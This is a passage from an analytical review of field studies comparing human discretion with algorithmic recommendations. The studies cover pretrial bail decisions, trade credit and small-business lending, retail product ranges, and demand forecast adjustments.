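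The weaker judges also seemed to become stricter after hearing the case of a defendant whom another judge had released and who had since been arrested for a serious violent crime. Such a case provides almost no information about the next defendant. After the first one, the weaker judges' release rate fell by 5.6 percentage points over their next four shifts, while the better judges' rate barely moved. The difference between the groups falls just short of statistical significance, although NBER's *Algorithms, Judicial Discretion, and Pretrial Decisions* (2024), a summary of the working paper, presents it as a clear contrast.

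Years on the bench, a law degree and party registration did not predict which judges were in the better group. Former police officers were about 25 percentage points less likely to be in it. In a survey that 28 of the judges answered, the better ones said they gave less weight than the others to race and more to mental health, drug use and the defendant's ability to pay.

All this fits the idea that good judges notice relevant facts and ignore irrelevant ones, but the conditions they set for release could also explain their results. The better judges ordered drug or alcohol treatment 9 percentage points more often than the others, and supervision 13 points more often. These conditions may change how a defendant behaves. A judge who sends an addict to treatment could have a low misconduct rate even if she is no better than her colleagues at predicting who will reoffend. If so, a court could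 get some of the same benefit by following the algorithm on whom to release and adding the treatment.

The weaker judges set money bail 10 points more often. Money bail also makes it less clear what counts as an override, because the study counts a defendant as released if he paid his bail and as detained if he couldn't. Among those released against a recommendation to detain, 82% had paid money bail. Some of their judges may have set an amount they expected to keep the defendant in jail. That would still be a failure of discretion, but the judge would have misjudged what the defendant could pay rather than how dangerous he was.

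### Whether judges were pursuing other aims

The most obvious defence of the judges is that they had goals other than minimising misconduct as the study measures it. A judge might accept more missed court dates in order to prevent violent crimes. She might care about racial disparities, or not want a young mother to lose her job. A judge who must stand for election might worry about press coverage if someone she released committed a murder.

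Angelova and colleagues test several versions of this objection. If judges cared mainly about serious offences, they should look better when only those count. But 94% of judges did worse than the algorithm when only violent crime counted. The share was 76% when only missed court dates counted, and 91% when each kind of misconduct was weighted by its estimated cost to society. Different views about which offences matter therefore can't explain much of the result.

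The less accurate judges weren't giving up accuracy for racial fairness either. Angelova and colleagues estimated how much more often each judge released white defendants than non-white defendants who were equally likely to misbehave. About a third of judges had a smaller gap than the algorithm, and these tended to be the judges who also did well on accuracy.

To account for judges' other aims, the study compares judges with the algorithm within groups of similar defendants. A judge who deliberately goes easy on the young, for example, will release some risky young people in place of safer older ones, and so look unskilled in the full sample. This preference doesn't affect the comparison among young defendants alone, because she is choosing only between young people. Still, 84% of judges did worse than the algorithm among defendants aged 25 or under, and 90% did worse among older ones. The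 share was at least 74% in every group, whether defendants were sorted by race, age, education or seriousness of the charge.

This is good evidence that the judges weren't pursuing the aims that these groups capture. It is weaker evidence against a preference for people who have jobs or care for children, because employment and childcare duties can vary a lot among defendants of the same age and education. The city's law doesn't allow judges to pursue such aims for their own sake, so an official could fairly say that judges who did so had failed at their task, but that alone wouldn't show that they were bad at predicting.

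At sentencing, judges may lawfully weigh much more than risk. Stevenson and Doleac (2024), in *Algorithmic Risk Assessment in the Hands of Humans*, studied Virginia, which gave judges a risk score for people convicted of certain nonviolent crimes, partly to find low-risk offenders who could safely stay out of prison. Judges responded by giving longer sentences than before to people with high scores and shorter ones to people with low scores. Stevenson and Doleac found no robust evidence that this reduced reoffending, and judges seemed to use the score less over time.

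Part of the reason was that judges were often lenient towards young offenders, even though youth is one of the strongest predictors of reoffending and raised their risk scores. Courts have long treated youth as a reason for a lighter sentence because they consider young people less to blame. Many of these decisions would look like prediction errors if we judged them only by reoffending, but the judges may have known the risk and accepted it. Stevenson and Doleac suggest that earlier studies may have overstated judges' mistakes for this reason.

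The Virginia results are therefore poor evidence that judges predict badly. They do show that using a score can produce disappointing results when it measures only one of the things a judge has to consider. Forcing judges to follow the score would have changed the purpose of sentences as well as the accuracy of judges' predictions.

### A randomised trial in Wisconsin

The strongest evidence on the other side comes from a randomised trial of the Public Safety Assessment in Dane County, Wisconsin. *Evaluating Prediction-based Interventions with Human Decision Makers In Mind* (2025) reports that assignment lasted 30 months between 2017 and 2019. Court staff numbered cases in the order they arrived, and the judge received the scores and a recommendation only if the number was even.

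The tool separately scores the risks that a defendant will miss court, commit a new crime and commit a new violent crime. A fixed formula then combines these scores with local policy to recommend either cash bail or a signature bond, which releases the defendant without a deposit. Ben-Michael and colleagues analysed 1,891 cases, about 40% of those in the trial, and describe the results as interim.

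| | Judge without the score | Judge with the score |
|---|---|---|
| Judge required cash bail | 25.2% | 25.6% |
| Tool recommended cash bail | 36.5% | 35.3% |
| Judge and tool disagreed | 30.1% | 24.5% |

The recommendations had a small effect on what judges decided. Judges disagreed with them 5.6 percentage points less often when they saw them, but required cash bail about as often as before. The share of wrong decisions was also about the same with and without the score, where a wrong decision means requiring cash bail from someone who would have behaved or a signature bond for someone who did not. In the wider literature, Dyevre and Shahvaroughi also find at most modest effects of such tools on bail and sentencing decisions. Recommendations can matter more in some settings, however. In *The Hidden Effects of Algorithmic Recommendations*, Albright finds that lenient recommendations raised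 lenient bail decisions by 30–40% in marginal cases.

A trial of this kind can only put upper and lower limits on how the tool would perform alone, but here the limits were narrow enough to show that the tool would have required cash bail unnecessarily more often than the judges did. For new violent crime, it would also have made more errors overall than judges working without it. For missed court dates, the judges did clearly better only if unnecessary cash bail is considered at least 1.63 times as bad as a missed appearance that cash bail might have prevented. The tool was not clearly better than the judges at any weighting of these two errors between 1 to 100 and 100 to 1.

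Ben-Michael and colleagues then looked for cases in which a judge should follow the tool when predicting new crimes. They found such cases only when the scores for missed appearances and new crimes were both fairly high and the tool had also flagged a risk of violence. Following the tool in these cases improved the guaranteed error rate by at most a fraction of a percentage point. They also gave the tool's inputs to Llama 3, a general-purpose language model from 2024, and asked it to decide. Like the Public Safety Assessment, it required unnecessary cash bail more often than the judges did.

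### Why the two bail studies disagree

Angelova and colleagues find that the algorithm outperforms nine judges out of ten, but Ben-Michael and colleagues find that judges outperform the algorithm. Much of the disagreement may come from how the two studies make the comparison. Angelova and colleagues hold the release rate fixed, so they test only whether the algorithm ranks defendants by risk better than judges do. Ben-Michael and colleagues test the tool at the county's threshold, which would have required cash bail from 36% of defendants, while judges required it from 25%.

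A strict threshold for cash bail causes many errors when most defendants behave. In the Dane County data, 18% of defendants missed court, 25% were arrested for a new crime and 5% for a new violent crime. If imposing cash bail unnecessarily is as bad as failing to impose it when it is needed, cash bail is right only for defendants who are more likely than not to misbehave, and there are few of them. Under that assumption, a stricter system can easily do worse than a more lenient one, however well it ranks defendants by risk.

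An algorithm can make more errors than a judge at its own threshold but fewer when it requires cash bail from the same number of people as she does. Suppose that 20 of 100 defendants would miss court. The judge requires cash bail from 25 people, including 8 of the 20, and makes 29 errors (17 unnecessary demands and 12 misses). The algorithm requires it from 36 people, including 12 of the 20, and makes 32 errors (24 unnecessary demands and 8 misses). If the algorithm instead required bail only from the 25 people with the highest risk scores, and 10 of the 20 were among them, it would make 25 errors (15 unnecessary demands and 10 misses).

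We don't know whether this happened in Dane County. If the tool ranked people well and was merely strict, we would expect it to miss fewer people who went on to misbehave, but the trial found no clear difference. The bounds on the tool's performance are too wide to be conclusive. An analysis of the same data that held the cash-bail rate fixed would be more informative about the judges' skill.

The judges also had different information. In Dane County they always had a police officer's sworn account of the incident, and defence lawyers sometimes told them about the defendant's job, family and time in the area, according to *Experimental Evaluation of Algorithm-Assisted Human Decision-Making* (2020). In the mid-Atlantic city, prosecutors almost never attended the hearing and public defenders said little. If overrides are worthwhile because judges have private information, judges should do better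 where they have more of it.

Judges may also respond differently to the same score. *Evaluating Prediction-based Interventions with Human Decision Makers In Mind* uses the Dane County data to simulate judges who are more or less responsive to the recommendation, and examines how this changes the trial's estimated effect. A result from one courthouse may therefore not hold in another, even with the same tool. The mid-Atlantic city's result may not hold elsewhere either, although with 62 judges it is less likely to depend on the habits of one or two.

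The choice of threshold would matter a great deal if a court limited discretion. The gain in the mid-Atlantic city is an estimate for a hypothetical policy in which the algorithm decides whom to release but each judge's release rate stays the same. A rule requiring judges to follow the recommendation would also impose the tool's threshold. In Dane County, that rule would have raised the share of defendants facing cash bail from about a quarter to more than a third.

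## The case for discretion: loan officers who know the borrower

Lenders often have more private information than the bail judges in the mid-Atlantic city, who had little. A supplier may have sold to the same shop for ten years, and a loan officer may question an applicant for half an hour. In one case, an employee of a struggling company told a supplier that he often had to wait a week before cashing his pay cheque. He also promised that the company would eventually pay its bill, because the supplier had offered it good terms from the start. A credit model's data would show only that the company paid late, while the supplier also knew why and could judge whether to believe the promise.

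Lenders distinguish soft information, which is private and hard to put into a data field, from hard information, such as income or past defaults. Supporters of discretion argue that a lender who always follows a model ignores the soft information. The loss should be largest with small companies, which leave few records for a model to use.

### Suppliers with a slider

Trade credit is a loan that a supplier makes by delivering goods and letting the customer pay later. Costello, Down and Mehta (2019), in *Machine + Man*, ran a randomised trial with Credit2B, a company that helps suppliers decide how much trade credit to give. Suppliers send Credit2B monthly records of what each customer owes and how promptly it pays. A neural network combines these records with financial statements, credit-bureau data and other sources to estimate the chance that a customer will pay on time. Credit2B uses this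 estimate to produce a score between 0 and 100 and a recommended credit line.

Before the trial, some suppliers' staff had to keep to the recommended credit line. Others could make small changes to it, or change it with a senior manager's approval. Most used the Credit2B report to document loan approvals, and the report showed only the model's figure.

On 30 November 2018, Credit2B gave a slider to about half of 428 suppliers, chosen at random. The slider started at the model's credit line, and the supplier could drag it towards "conservative" or "aggressive". Suppliers were told to move it if they had private information about the customer. Moving it also changed the figure in the report, so the supplier had paperwork to support its own judgement. The other suppliers saw no change, and neither group knew about the experiment.

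Credit2B did not save the slider positions, so Costello and colleagues instead measured the gap between what each customer owed and the model's recommended line. Before the trial, this gap averaged about 51% of the recommended line in both groups. It then grew by 18 percentage points more among suppliers with the slider than among those without it (the paper calls this an 18% larger increase).

Suppliers with the slider did not lend more in total than the others. They made many small cuts and fewer large increases, and moved credit towards customers with lower scores. They seem to have used soft information more to back customers they thought the model undervalued than to avoid bad borrowers, the use that earlier research had mostly studied. Some evidence suggests they were acting on knowledge rather than on a whim. Suppliers had written a comment in the past year in the files of 18% of customers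 who owed an amount far from the model's credit line, compared with 6% of those who owed an amount close to it. One supplier wrote, "Heard rumor that they lost their largest customer."

### What happened to the loans

Costello and colleagues recorded how each supplier divided its credit among customers in December, then followed those customers through January and February. The suppliers with the slider had chosen better on average. The share of their lending that became overdue fell by 13% more than in the control group, and their customers were less likely to be sent to a collection agency. Their customers' average score from Experian, a separate credit bureau, also rose by 2.8 points more on a 100-point scale.

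Almost all of this gain came from private companies that had no account on Facebook, Twitter or LinkedIn. These companies publish no financial statements, and little other public information about them exists. Their Experian scores rose by 3.9 points more than in the control group. For public companies, and for private ones with a social media account, the differences were small and not statistically significant.

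Costello and colleagues take this to mean that credit models now use unconventional data well enough that human judgement adds nothing, even for many small private firms. But suppliers with the slider did not significantly increase their departures from the model for companies with social media accounts. If they hardly used their extra discretion on these companies, we would expect little effect on loan performance, and we can't tell from the result whether their adjustments would have been good ones.

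Extra discretion worsened credit risk for customers with an above-average number of suppliers. Those suppliers were probably competing to keep them. More of these customers' debts went to collection agencies, and late payments also rose, though the rise in late payments is significant only at the 10% level. Credit2B's score for these customers fell by 1.2 points more than in the control group. The Experian score, which Costello and colleagues prefer because suppliers' lending doesn't feed into it, fell by a statistically insignificant 0.8 points.

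A supplier might accept these risks to sell more goods. Sales orders rose by 0.68 log points more among suppliers with the slider, which is close to a doubling. The model predicts only whether customers will pay on time. If suppliers were accepting risk to increase sales, judging them only by late payments would miss much of what they were trying to achieve.

There are reasons to be cautious about the sales figure, however. Its margin of error runs from almost no effect to far more than a doubling. The order data come partly from customers' own projections, and it is odd that orders nearly doubled when total credit did not rise. The data also give only one total per supplier, so they can't show that the extra orders came from the customers for whom suppliers took more risk.

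### More discretion against less

Costello and colleagues randomised how much discretion suppliers had, and no group in the trial simply followed the model. Suppliers in the control group could still depart from the recommended credit line, and did so by a lot on average, although the paper sometimes describes this group as the model alone. The researchers found that some extra discretion helped when suppliers already had a fair amount.

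A strict rule might have done better than either arrangement. Suppose both groups were already departing from the algorithm in harmful ways, out of habit or favouritism, and the slider added some well-informed departures. The slider group would then do better than the control group, but both might still do worse than the algorithm-alone benchmark. The hiring study has the opposite problem, because more exceptions went with worse results there but might still have beaten a strict rule.

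Random assignment does give the trial one clear advantage over the hiring study. The suppliers with more discretion did not have easier customers or a worse-fitting model, except by chance. But the follow-up lasted only two months, and nobody could observe whether suppliers also changed how closely they watched their customers. The researchers had not registered in advance which groups of customers they would compare. They partly answered this objection by letting a machine-learning method search for the customers on whom suppliers used the slider most, and it picked out much the same groups. (Costello served on Credit2B's advisory board.)

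### A lender that brought its officers back

*The Value of Man in AI + Man* (Chen, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) comes closer to a comparison with the algorithm alone. It examines a Chinese company that lends to small businesses. Loan officers made all the lending decisions from 2016 to 2020, and an AI model made them all from 2021. In mid-2023 the company hired experienced officers from other lenders and gave them the final say over the model's recommendations.

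The company's change of mind is weak evidence that officers improve on the model. Regulators had capped the company's interest rate at 24%, so higher rates could no longer offset high risk. Competition was also pushing the company towards new kinds of borrower, for whom it expected soft information to matter more.

The model uses over 20,000 variables to recommend whether to lend, how much, at what interest rate and for how long. It suggests terms even when it recommends refusal. The company then assigns the application at random to a loan officer, who meets online for about 30 minutes with the applicant and the employee who prepared the application. The officer sets the final terms and has to write down the reasons.

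The study covers 18,490 loans that 24 officers approved in 2024. The model had recommended refusing 61% of them. On average, the officers set higher credit limits than the model recommended (about 162,000 yuan versus 127,000), lower interest rates (14.5% versus 18.2%) and longer terms (25 months versus 17).

### Estimating the model's profit

The profit on a loan is the value today of everything the borrower pays back, including anything recovered after a default, minus the amount lent. Chen and colleagues can calculate this from the company's records for the terms that the officer chose. For the model's terms they have to estimate it. They then measure the officer's contribution as

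$$100 \times \frac{\text{profit on officer's terms} - \text{estimated profit on model's terms}}{\text{amount actually borrowed}}.$$

They illustrate the method with a borrower to whom the model would have given half as much credit.

| | Officer's terms | Model's terms |
|---|---|---|
| Credit limit | ¥200,000 | ¥100,000 |
| Interest rate | 13.8% | 15.8% |
| Amount borrowed | ¥100,000 | ¥50,000 (assumed) |
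| Profit | ¥5,933 | ¥3,491 (estimated) |

The borrower drew half of the officer's limit, so the calculation assumes he would also have drawn half of the model's. It also assumes he would have repaid on the same schedule, with each repayment of principal halved, and applies the model's interest rate to what he still owed. The officer's terms earned 2,442 yuan more than the model's would have, or 2.4% of the amount borrowed.

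Across all the loans, the average profit was 13,153 yuan on the officers' terms and an estimated 12,109 yuan on the model's. The officers' contribution averaged 0.2% of the amount borrowed, with a standard deviation of about 6 percentage points. In slides from May 2026, Chen and colleagues report that officers added value on 57% of loans and reduced it on the other 43%, sometimes by more than 20% of the amount borrowed.

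### How much to trust the average

Much of the officers' advantage seems to come from lending more. Differences in loan size account for about 37% of the variation in their contribution, compared with about 4% for differences in interest rate. In the worked example, the officer earned 5.9% on the money lent, while the model would have earned 7.0%. The averages for the whole sample also show a lower return for the officers, with profit at about 8.1% of the credit limit on their terms and 9.5% on the model's.

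Whether the officers did better than the model depends on what the company could have done with the money it didn't lend. If it had spare money and too few borrowers, larger loans at lower rates were a good idea. If it was short of money, it might have earned more by lending 50,000 yuan to each of two borrowers on the model's terms, but the calculation leaves out what the second loan would have earned.

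The assumption about default is more serious. Chen and colleagues assume that borrowers would have been just as likely to default on the model's terms as on the officer's. This may be roughly right when the officer and the model both recommended lending and differed only over the terms, but in most of these cases the model had recommended refusal. For those cases, they assume that the company would have lent the money to somebody else, and they give this other borrower the repayment record of the person the officer approved. If an officer overrides a refusal and the borrower stops paying, the estimate for the model therefore also includes a borrower who stops paying, so it largely leaves out the benefit of refusing a bad loan.

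They check this by repeating their analysis without the loans that defaulted, and the factors associated with good and bad decisions stay much the same. But this removes the cases in which the model was most likely to have been right to recommend refusal, so the check can't show whether the officers were right to override those recommendations.

The interest rate on these replacement loans is also debatable. Chen and colleagues use the average rate that officers set on loans approved in the previous month. A company that always followed its model would presumably charge the model's higher rates, but it would have rejected 61% of these borrowers and might have struggled to find enough others. The estimated advantage could therefore be too high or too low, and the average is small enough that different assumptions might reverse it. Chen and colleagues try several in their robustness tests but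 report only how the associations change, not the average.

The study also has no data on rejected applicants, because privacy law forbids the company from keeping it. This would cause a severe selective labels problem if officers often refused people whom the model would have accepted, but company staff told the researchers that this was rare. If so, officer and model agreed on nearly all the missing cases, and almost all the overrides in the study are loans that officers approved against the model's recommendation. The sample also excludes 6,791 loans because borrowers had not yet finished repaying them.

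Lending too much may also have cost this company less than it would cost other lenders. Chen and colleagues say the company usually recovers at least the principal, because China does not allow personal bankruptcy and the company's collectors may contact a debtor's relatives and business associates. An officer who overrode refusals this often might do much more damage in a country where borrowers can go bankrupt.

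### When officers did better or worse

Comparisons between loans are more useful than the overall average because many errors in the model's profit estimates should affect all kinds of loan alike. Chen and colleagues used the officers' written reasons to identify the soft information the officers had relied on. One officer, for instance, noted that the applicant's two daughters had little debt and were willing to support the business. Research assistants sorted 2,000 sets of comments by topic, and the researchers trained a language model to classify the rest.

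The table shows how the officers' contribution differed between loans with each feature and other loans, in percentage points of the amount borrowed. A dagger marks differences that are not statistically significant at the 5% level.

| Feature of the loan | All of 2024 | January–June | July–December |
|---|---|---|---|
| Long comment from officer | +0.37 | +0.26† | +0.48 |
| Comment on business prospects | +0.22 | +0.02† | +0.47 |
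| Comment on family support | +0.46 | +0.20† | +0.79 |
| Explanation of a lawsuit or odd cash flow | +0.44 | +0.40 | +0.48 |
| Referral by a client or acquaintance | +0.22 | +0.27 | +0.15† |
| Officer and borrower from same province | −1.00 | −1.57 | −0.31† |
| Application from a remote area | −0.60 | −0.88 | −0.20† |
| Officer behind colleagues on approvals | −0.70 | −0.60 | −0.94 |
| Borrower has loans elsewhere | −1.47 | −1.32 | −1.72 |
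| Officer asked for documents the model had used | −0.48 | −0.35 | −0.74 |
| Approval at the busiest hours | −0.23 | −0.00† | −0.60 |
| Approval close to a holiday | −0.39 | −0.22† | −0.85 |

Officers contributed more when they recorded soft information and less when they had reasons to be lenient, such as sharing a home province with the borrower or being under pressure to approve more loans. The company shows each officer's progress on a large screen in the meeting room. Officers also did worse at busy times, probably because they were tired.

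Chen and colleagues interpret two of the features as signs of algorithm aversion, which is reluctance to rely on an algorithm even where it predicts better. The first is asking for documents that the model had already processed, and the second is approving a loan to somebody who has loans elsewhere. They count the second because models are better at such complicated cases and officers should know to defer to them. But it is a poor measure of aversion, since it shows that officers do worse on complicated loans but does not show that they distrust the model.

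The evidence for soft information is less secure than it looks. Officers must justify their decisions, so they may write longer comments when they want to lend much more than the model suggested. Because larger loans tend to increase the officer's measured contribution, longer comments would then be associated with higher profit even if they contained nothing useful. One robustness test largely removes the effect of loan size by assuming that people would have borrowed the same amount up to the model's limit. In that test, only two of the five signs of soft information remain significant, one of them only at the 10% level. The shared province, remote areas, pressure to approve loans and loans elsewhere all remain clearly significant.

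Chen and colleagues consider the test's assumption unrealistic, because people with higher limits do borrow more. Even so, their study gives stronger evidence that officers lose money in certain conditions than that they make money by using soft information. Together, these features explain only about 3% of the variation in officers' contributions, so a company couldn't use them to decide in advance which overrides to allow.

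### The July 2024 pay policy

In the first half of 2024 the officers received a salary and a bonus, and the company did not explicitly consider how their loans performed. From 1 July it judged them on the number of loans they approved and the default rate of loans from the previous 12 months, giving each measure equal weight.

Some of the problems then shrank. Officers had contributed 1.57 points less on loans to people from their own province, and that gap fell to a statistically insignificant 0.31 points. The penalty for remote areas also fell. Comments about family support and business prospects became more closely associated with profit, as we would expect if officers were looking harder for relevant facts.

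Losses increased, however, on loans to borrowers who also had loans elsewhere, and on loans that officers approved at the busiest hours or while they were behind their colleagues. Chen and colleagues suggest that officers relied less on the model once their pay depended on loan quality, and that the extra care tired them out. An officer who expects to lose pay for her mistakes may trust her own judgement more, even when the model's is better.

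The company changed everybody's pay on the same day, so there is no comparison group of officers on the old terms. At about the same time, it separated the officers' department from the one that finds new customers, which could also have reduced the pressure to approve weak applications. The loans from the second half of the year are an unusual selection because they include only those fully repaid by the time the researchers collected the data. The policy changed where officers did well and badly, but Chen and colleagues do not report whether the officers' average contribution rose, so it may not have made them better overall.

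### What happens when a bank pays for volume

Agarwal and Ben-David (2014), in *Loan Prospecting and the Loss of Soft Information*, studied a change in the opposite direction. A large American bank had paid its small-business loan officers a fixed salary. In 2005 it cut the salary of about half its officers in New England by 20% and added a bonus. The bonus formula gave half its weight to the value of the loans they made, a quarter to the number of loans and a quarter to the speed of decisions.

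The bank hoped that officers would find new customers. Applications didn't rise, but officers on the new terms made 31% more loans, and their average loan was 15% larger. The default rate rose by 24%, even though the approved borrowers looked no worse on paper.

Agarwal and Ben-David conclude that officers approved applicants whose hard information was good and ignored warning signs from interviews. If so, the result supports both sides of the argument. Soft information had been preventing some bad loans, as supporters of discretion would expect, but officers stopped acting on it when doing so cost them money. The bank could not easily detect this because the file did not show what they had ignored.

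The inference is indirect, because the researchers could not observe soft information. Part of the increase in defaults came from the larger loans, which may be harder to repay regardless of what the officer knew about the borrower. The bank also did not assign officers to groups at random, but according to which of two personnel computer systems their branch used after a merger. Agarwal and Ben-David found no significant differences between the groups' applications or loans in the previous year, which makes it less likely that the groups already differed.

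The new loans also made the bank's statistical default model less reliable, because it predicted well for loans of the usual size but not for the unusually large ones that officers had begun to make. A lender that keeps its officers to correct a model therefore has to watch whether they are making kinds of loans that are rare in the model's data.

### Replacing a model and correcting one

Two other studies seem to contradict the case for discretion, because they find that algorithms make better lending decisions than people. *Assessing Human Information Processing in Lending Decisions* (Liu 2020) examined more than 30,000 loans from a Chinese lender that had no algorithm. Its officers read each applicant's file, phoned the applicant if they wanted to know more, and decided how much to lend. Liu trained a machine-learning model on the files to predict repayment, and estimated that profit would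 have been at least 38% higher if the lender had given the larger loans to the applicants the model rated safest.

Liu identified 147 facts in the files that were useful for predicting repayment. The officers used between 25 and 56 of them, and mostly combined them additively. Striking figures, such as a very large fall in some item in the accounts, are more common among people who default (28% have one, compared with 16% of those who repay), but officers cut loans too much in response to them.

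The second study, *Rise of the Machines* by Jansen, Nguyen and Shams (2025), concerns car loans. According to Chen and colleagues, automated underwriting outperformed human underwriters because the humans handled hard information less well in complicated cases and had an incentive to offer loans too cheaply to win customers. Similarly, suppliers in the slider trial took more risk with the customers they were competing for.

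Neither study measures overrides, because in both of them people did the whole job without a recommendation. They had to weigh all the hard information themselves, which people do badly. Someone correcting a model's recommendation can leave that part to the model and add only information the model lacks.

Suppose an applicant's file shows a sharp fall in cash, and a model correctly estimates from the file a 10% chance of default. An officer without the model is alarmed by the fall and estimates 16%. She then calls the applicant and learns that he spent the money on a new oven for his bakery. Given this information, the true risk is 6%, 4 points lower than the model's estimate. She subtracts 4 points from her own estimate and gets 12%, which is less accurate than the model's 10% despite the useful call. If she had started from the model's 10% and subtracted the same 4 points, she would have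 got the right answer.

Liu's results provide some support for this division of labour. He built a second set of models to predict what each officer would decide from the file alone. He used the difference between the predicted and actual decisions as a measure of soft information, and it strongly predicted how loans turned out. So the officers seem to have learned something useful on the telephone, even though they read the files badly.

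But an officer who sees a recommendation may also reconsider information the model has already used. She might look at the fall in cash again, decide that 10% is too low, and bring back the error that the model had avoided. The Chinese officers who asked for documents that the model had already processed may have done something similar. They contributed less to profit than other officers, although the difference is no longer significant once Chen and colleagues control for all the other loan features.

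In Liu's study, striking figures helped in one way, by prompting officers to gather more soft information. This makes sense if a call takes time, because asking about a sudden change in an applicant's accounts is likely to reveal more than asking about a figure that has hardly moved. A lender that leaves the hard information to a model might still want to show its officers the unusual figures, so that they know whom to call.

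## When managers' changes to stock, price and demand recommendations help

Retailers make thousands of decisions a week about stock and prices, and sales figures show the results within days or weeks, while a lender may wait a year or more to find out whether an override was right. A retailer can also follow the algorithm's recommendation in some randomly chosen cases and let its managers decide in the rest, which a court could hardly do with defendants. Some companies have run such experiments, which measure the algorithm-alone benchmark directly instead of estimating it.

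### Keeping products that a tool would drop

Kesavan and Kushwaha (2020), in *Field Experiment on the Profit Implications of Merchants’ Discretionary Power to Override*, worked with a car parts retailer whose tool picked out products that particular stores should stop selling. Merchants, the staff who manage the product range, could overrule the tool and keep a product.

For each of about 4,400 products, the retailer followed the tool in a random 15% of the relevant stores and let merchants decide in the other 85%. Kesavan and Kushwaha then compared each product's earnings, minus the cost of holding stock, between the two groups of stores.

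Merchants' overrides cut profitability by 5.77% on average. They raised it for products in the growth stage, when sales are still climbing, but lowered it for mature and declining products. In the robustness checks, the gain on a growth product was usually two to four times the loss on a mature or declining one. Growth products must have been a small minority, since the average effect was still negative. The difference between stages is also more reliable than the average effect. It is significant at the 1% level in every check, while the average effect is mostly significant only at the 10% level.

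Merchants probably did better on growth products because a new part's past sales are a poor predictor of its future demand. Few owners need a replacement part for a car model that came out two years ago, but many will in another three years. A tool that relies on sales records might drop the part, while a merchant who knows how many of those cars are on the road would keep it. Merchants can add little for a part that has sold for fifteen years, because the tool already has plenty of data on it. They may also have kept some old products just because the stores had always stocked them.

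### Large and small changes to forecasts

The car-parts tool recommended a yes-or-no decision. Many companies also use software to forecast how much of each product they will sell, and planners can raise or lower the figure before anyone orders stock. *Effective forecasting and judgmental adjustments* (Fildes, Goodwin and colleagues, 2009) compared more than 60,000 of these forecasts with actual sales at four companies. Three made medicines, food and household products, and the fourth was a retailer.

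They measured accuracy by the absolute percentage error, which is the gap between the forecast and actual sales as a percentage of actual sales. Suppose the software forecasts sales of 100 cases and planners raise this to 140 because a promotion is coming. If the company sells 125 cases, the software's error is 25/125, or 20%, and the planners' error is 15/125, or 12%. If it sells 110, the planners were right to expect more, but they increased the error from 9% to 27%. Their change helps only if sales exceed 120, the midpoint between the two forecasts. A planner therefore has to choose the right direction and avoid moving the forecast more than twice as far as necessary.

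*Producing more efficient demand forecasts* (Fildes, Goodwin and colleagues, 2006), an earlier version of the study, gives separate results for upward and downward changes. In the table, a change is large if it was bigger than the median change in the same direction at that company.

| | Median error, before → after | Mean error, before → after | Small changes in right direction | Large changes in right direction |
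|---|---|---|---|---|
| Manufacturers, upward | 20% → 18% | 29% → 40% | 55% | 74% |
| Manufacturers, downward | 21% → 16% | 47% → 27% | 63% | 79% |
| Retailer, upward | 21% → 43% | 32% → 65% | 36% | 61% |
| Retailer, downward | 25% → 21% | 41% → 29% | 77% | 82% |

Downward changes improved the forecasts at both the retailer and the manufacturers. Upward changes roughly doubled the error at the retailer. At the manufacturers, they slightly reduced the median error but raised the mean, which suggests that most did little harm and a minority were badly wrong.

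Larger changes were more often in the right direction. Fildes and colleagues suggest this is because planners make a big change only when they have firm information, such as a confirmed promotion, and make a small one to be cautious when they have only a vague impression. The published article reports that small changes often reduced accuracy. The manufacturers' planners changed between 61% and 92% of all forecasts, so many of their changes were probably tinkering rather than responses to unusual events.

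Optimism explains much of the difference between upward and downward changes. Planners tended to raise forecasts too far and cut them too little. A change that is in the right direction but too small always improves the forecast. At both the manufacturers and the retailer, 46% of downward changes were of this kind, compared with only 34% of the manufacturers' upward changes and 17% of the retailer's.

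At the manufacturers, 33% of the changes that followed a wrong-way change also went the wrong way. Among upward changes the figure was 43%. If planners had been right about a promotion and wrong only about the month, they should rarely have been wrong again the next month.

The error measure and the sales data both make upward changes look worse than they were. The percentage error has no upper limit when a forecast is too high but can't exceed 100% when it is too low, so it penalizes high forecasts more heavily. Companies also record sales rather than demand. If planners cut a forecast and the company runs out of stock as a result, its sales will be low and the cut will look correct. But the percentage measure can't explain why half of the retailer's upward changes went in the wrong direction. Stock shortages could explain part of that, but only if they were common.

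The retailer's planners were also adjusting forecasts from poor software, which were less accurate than assuming that next week's sales would equal this week's. The planners may have been right to distrust the software, but their upward changes made the forecasts worse.

In a later analysis, *Forecast value added in demand planning*, Fildes, Goodwin and De Baets (2025) pooled about 147,000 forecasts from six studies. Planners' changes typically improved accuracy for only just over half of products. Upward changes again did worse than downward ones, and large downward changes did best. The analysis found only weak evidence that planners made good use of information the software lacked. Planners seemed instead to react to irrelevant or uninformative cues.

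### From better forecasts to higher profits

*Profit Implications of Judgmental Adjustments to Forecast Inputs* (Kesavan, Kushwaha and Steele, 2025) tested whether letting merchants change sales forecasts affected profit at a chain selling spare parts. An algorithm used the forecasts to decide which stores should stock each product. In an experiment covering 17,476 products and 24 merchants, the chain let merchants change the forecasts for some products before the algorithm ran and left the forecasts unchanged for others. Profitability was 4.92% higher when merchants could change the forecasts, which is synergy unless they would have done even better without the algorithm.

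The researchers also tested whether merchants' changes contained useful information. Let *e* be the error in the algorithm's forecast and *h* the merchant's change, so that the final error is *e* + *h*. The spread of the final errors is

$$\text{Var}(e+h) = \text{Var}(e) + \text{Var}(h) + 2\,\text{Cov}(e,h).$$

A merchant who changes forecasts at random increases the variance of the forecast errors by Var(*h*), the variance of her changes. To reduce the error variance, she has to raise forecasts that are too low and lower those that are too high, which makes the covariance between her changes and the original errors negative. This covariance must be below −½Var(*h*) to outweigh the variation she adds, so a merchant with some real knowledge can still make forecasts worse. In the experiment, Var(*h*) was 2,361 and the covariance was −2,065, so the error variance fell by about 1,770.

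These figures imply that when merchants changed a forecast by 100 units, it needed a correction of about 87 units on average. That is well above the break-even point of 50, which applies for the same reason that sales had to exceed 120 in the promotion example. Kesavan and colleagues treat this as a sign that merchants had private information, and they show that merchants were not just shifting every forecast by a constant amount. But merchants would get the same result if they were better than the algorithm at interpreting facts they both had.

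The improvement again came largely from new products. Merchants reduced the average squared error by about 60% on growth products but barely changed it on established ones. The extra profit also came mostly from high-margin products, with the tenth that earned the most accounting for about two-thirds of it and the top fifth for almost all. Merchants changed forecasts for cheap products nearly as often as for valuable ones, but on some groups of low-earning products their changes slightly reduced profit. Merchants may have taken more care when more money was at stake.

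Merchants' changes raised profit more for products from large suppliers than for those from small ones, but improved forecast accuracy about equally for both. A company that judged its merchants by forecast error alone would therefore have missed part of their contribution to profit.

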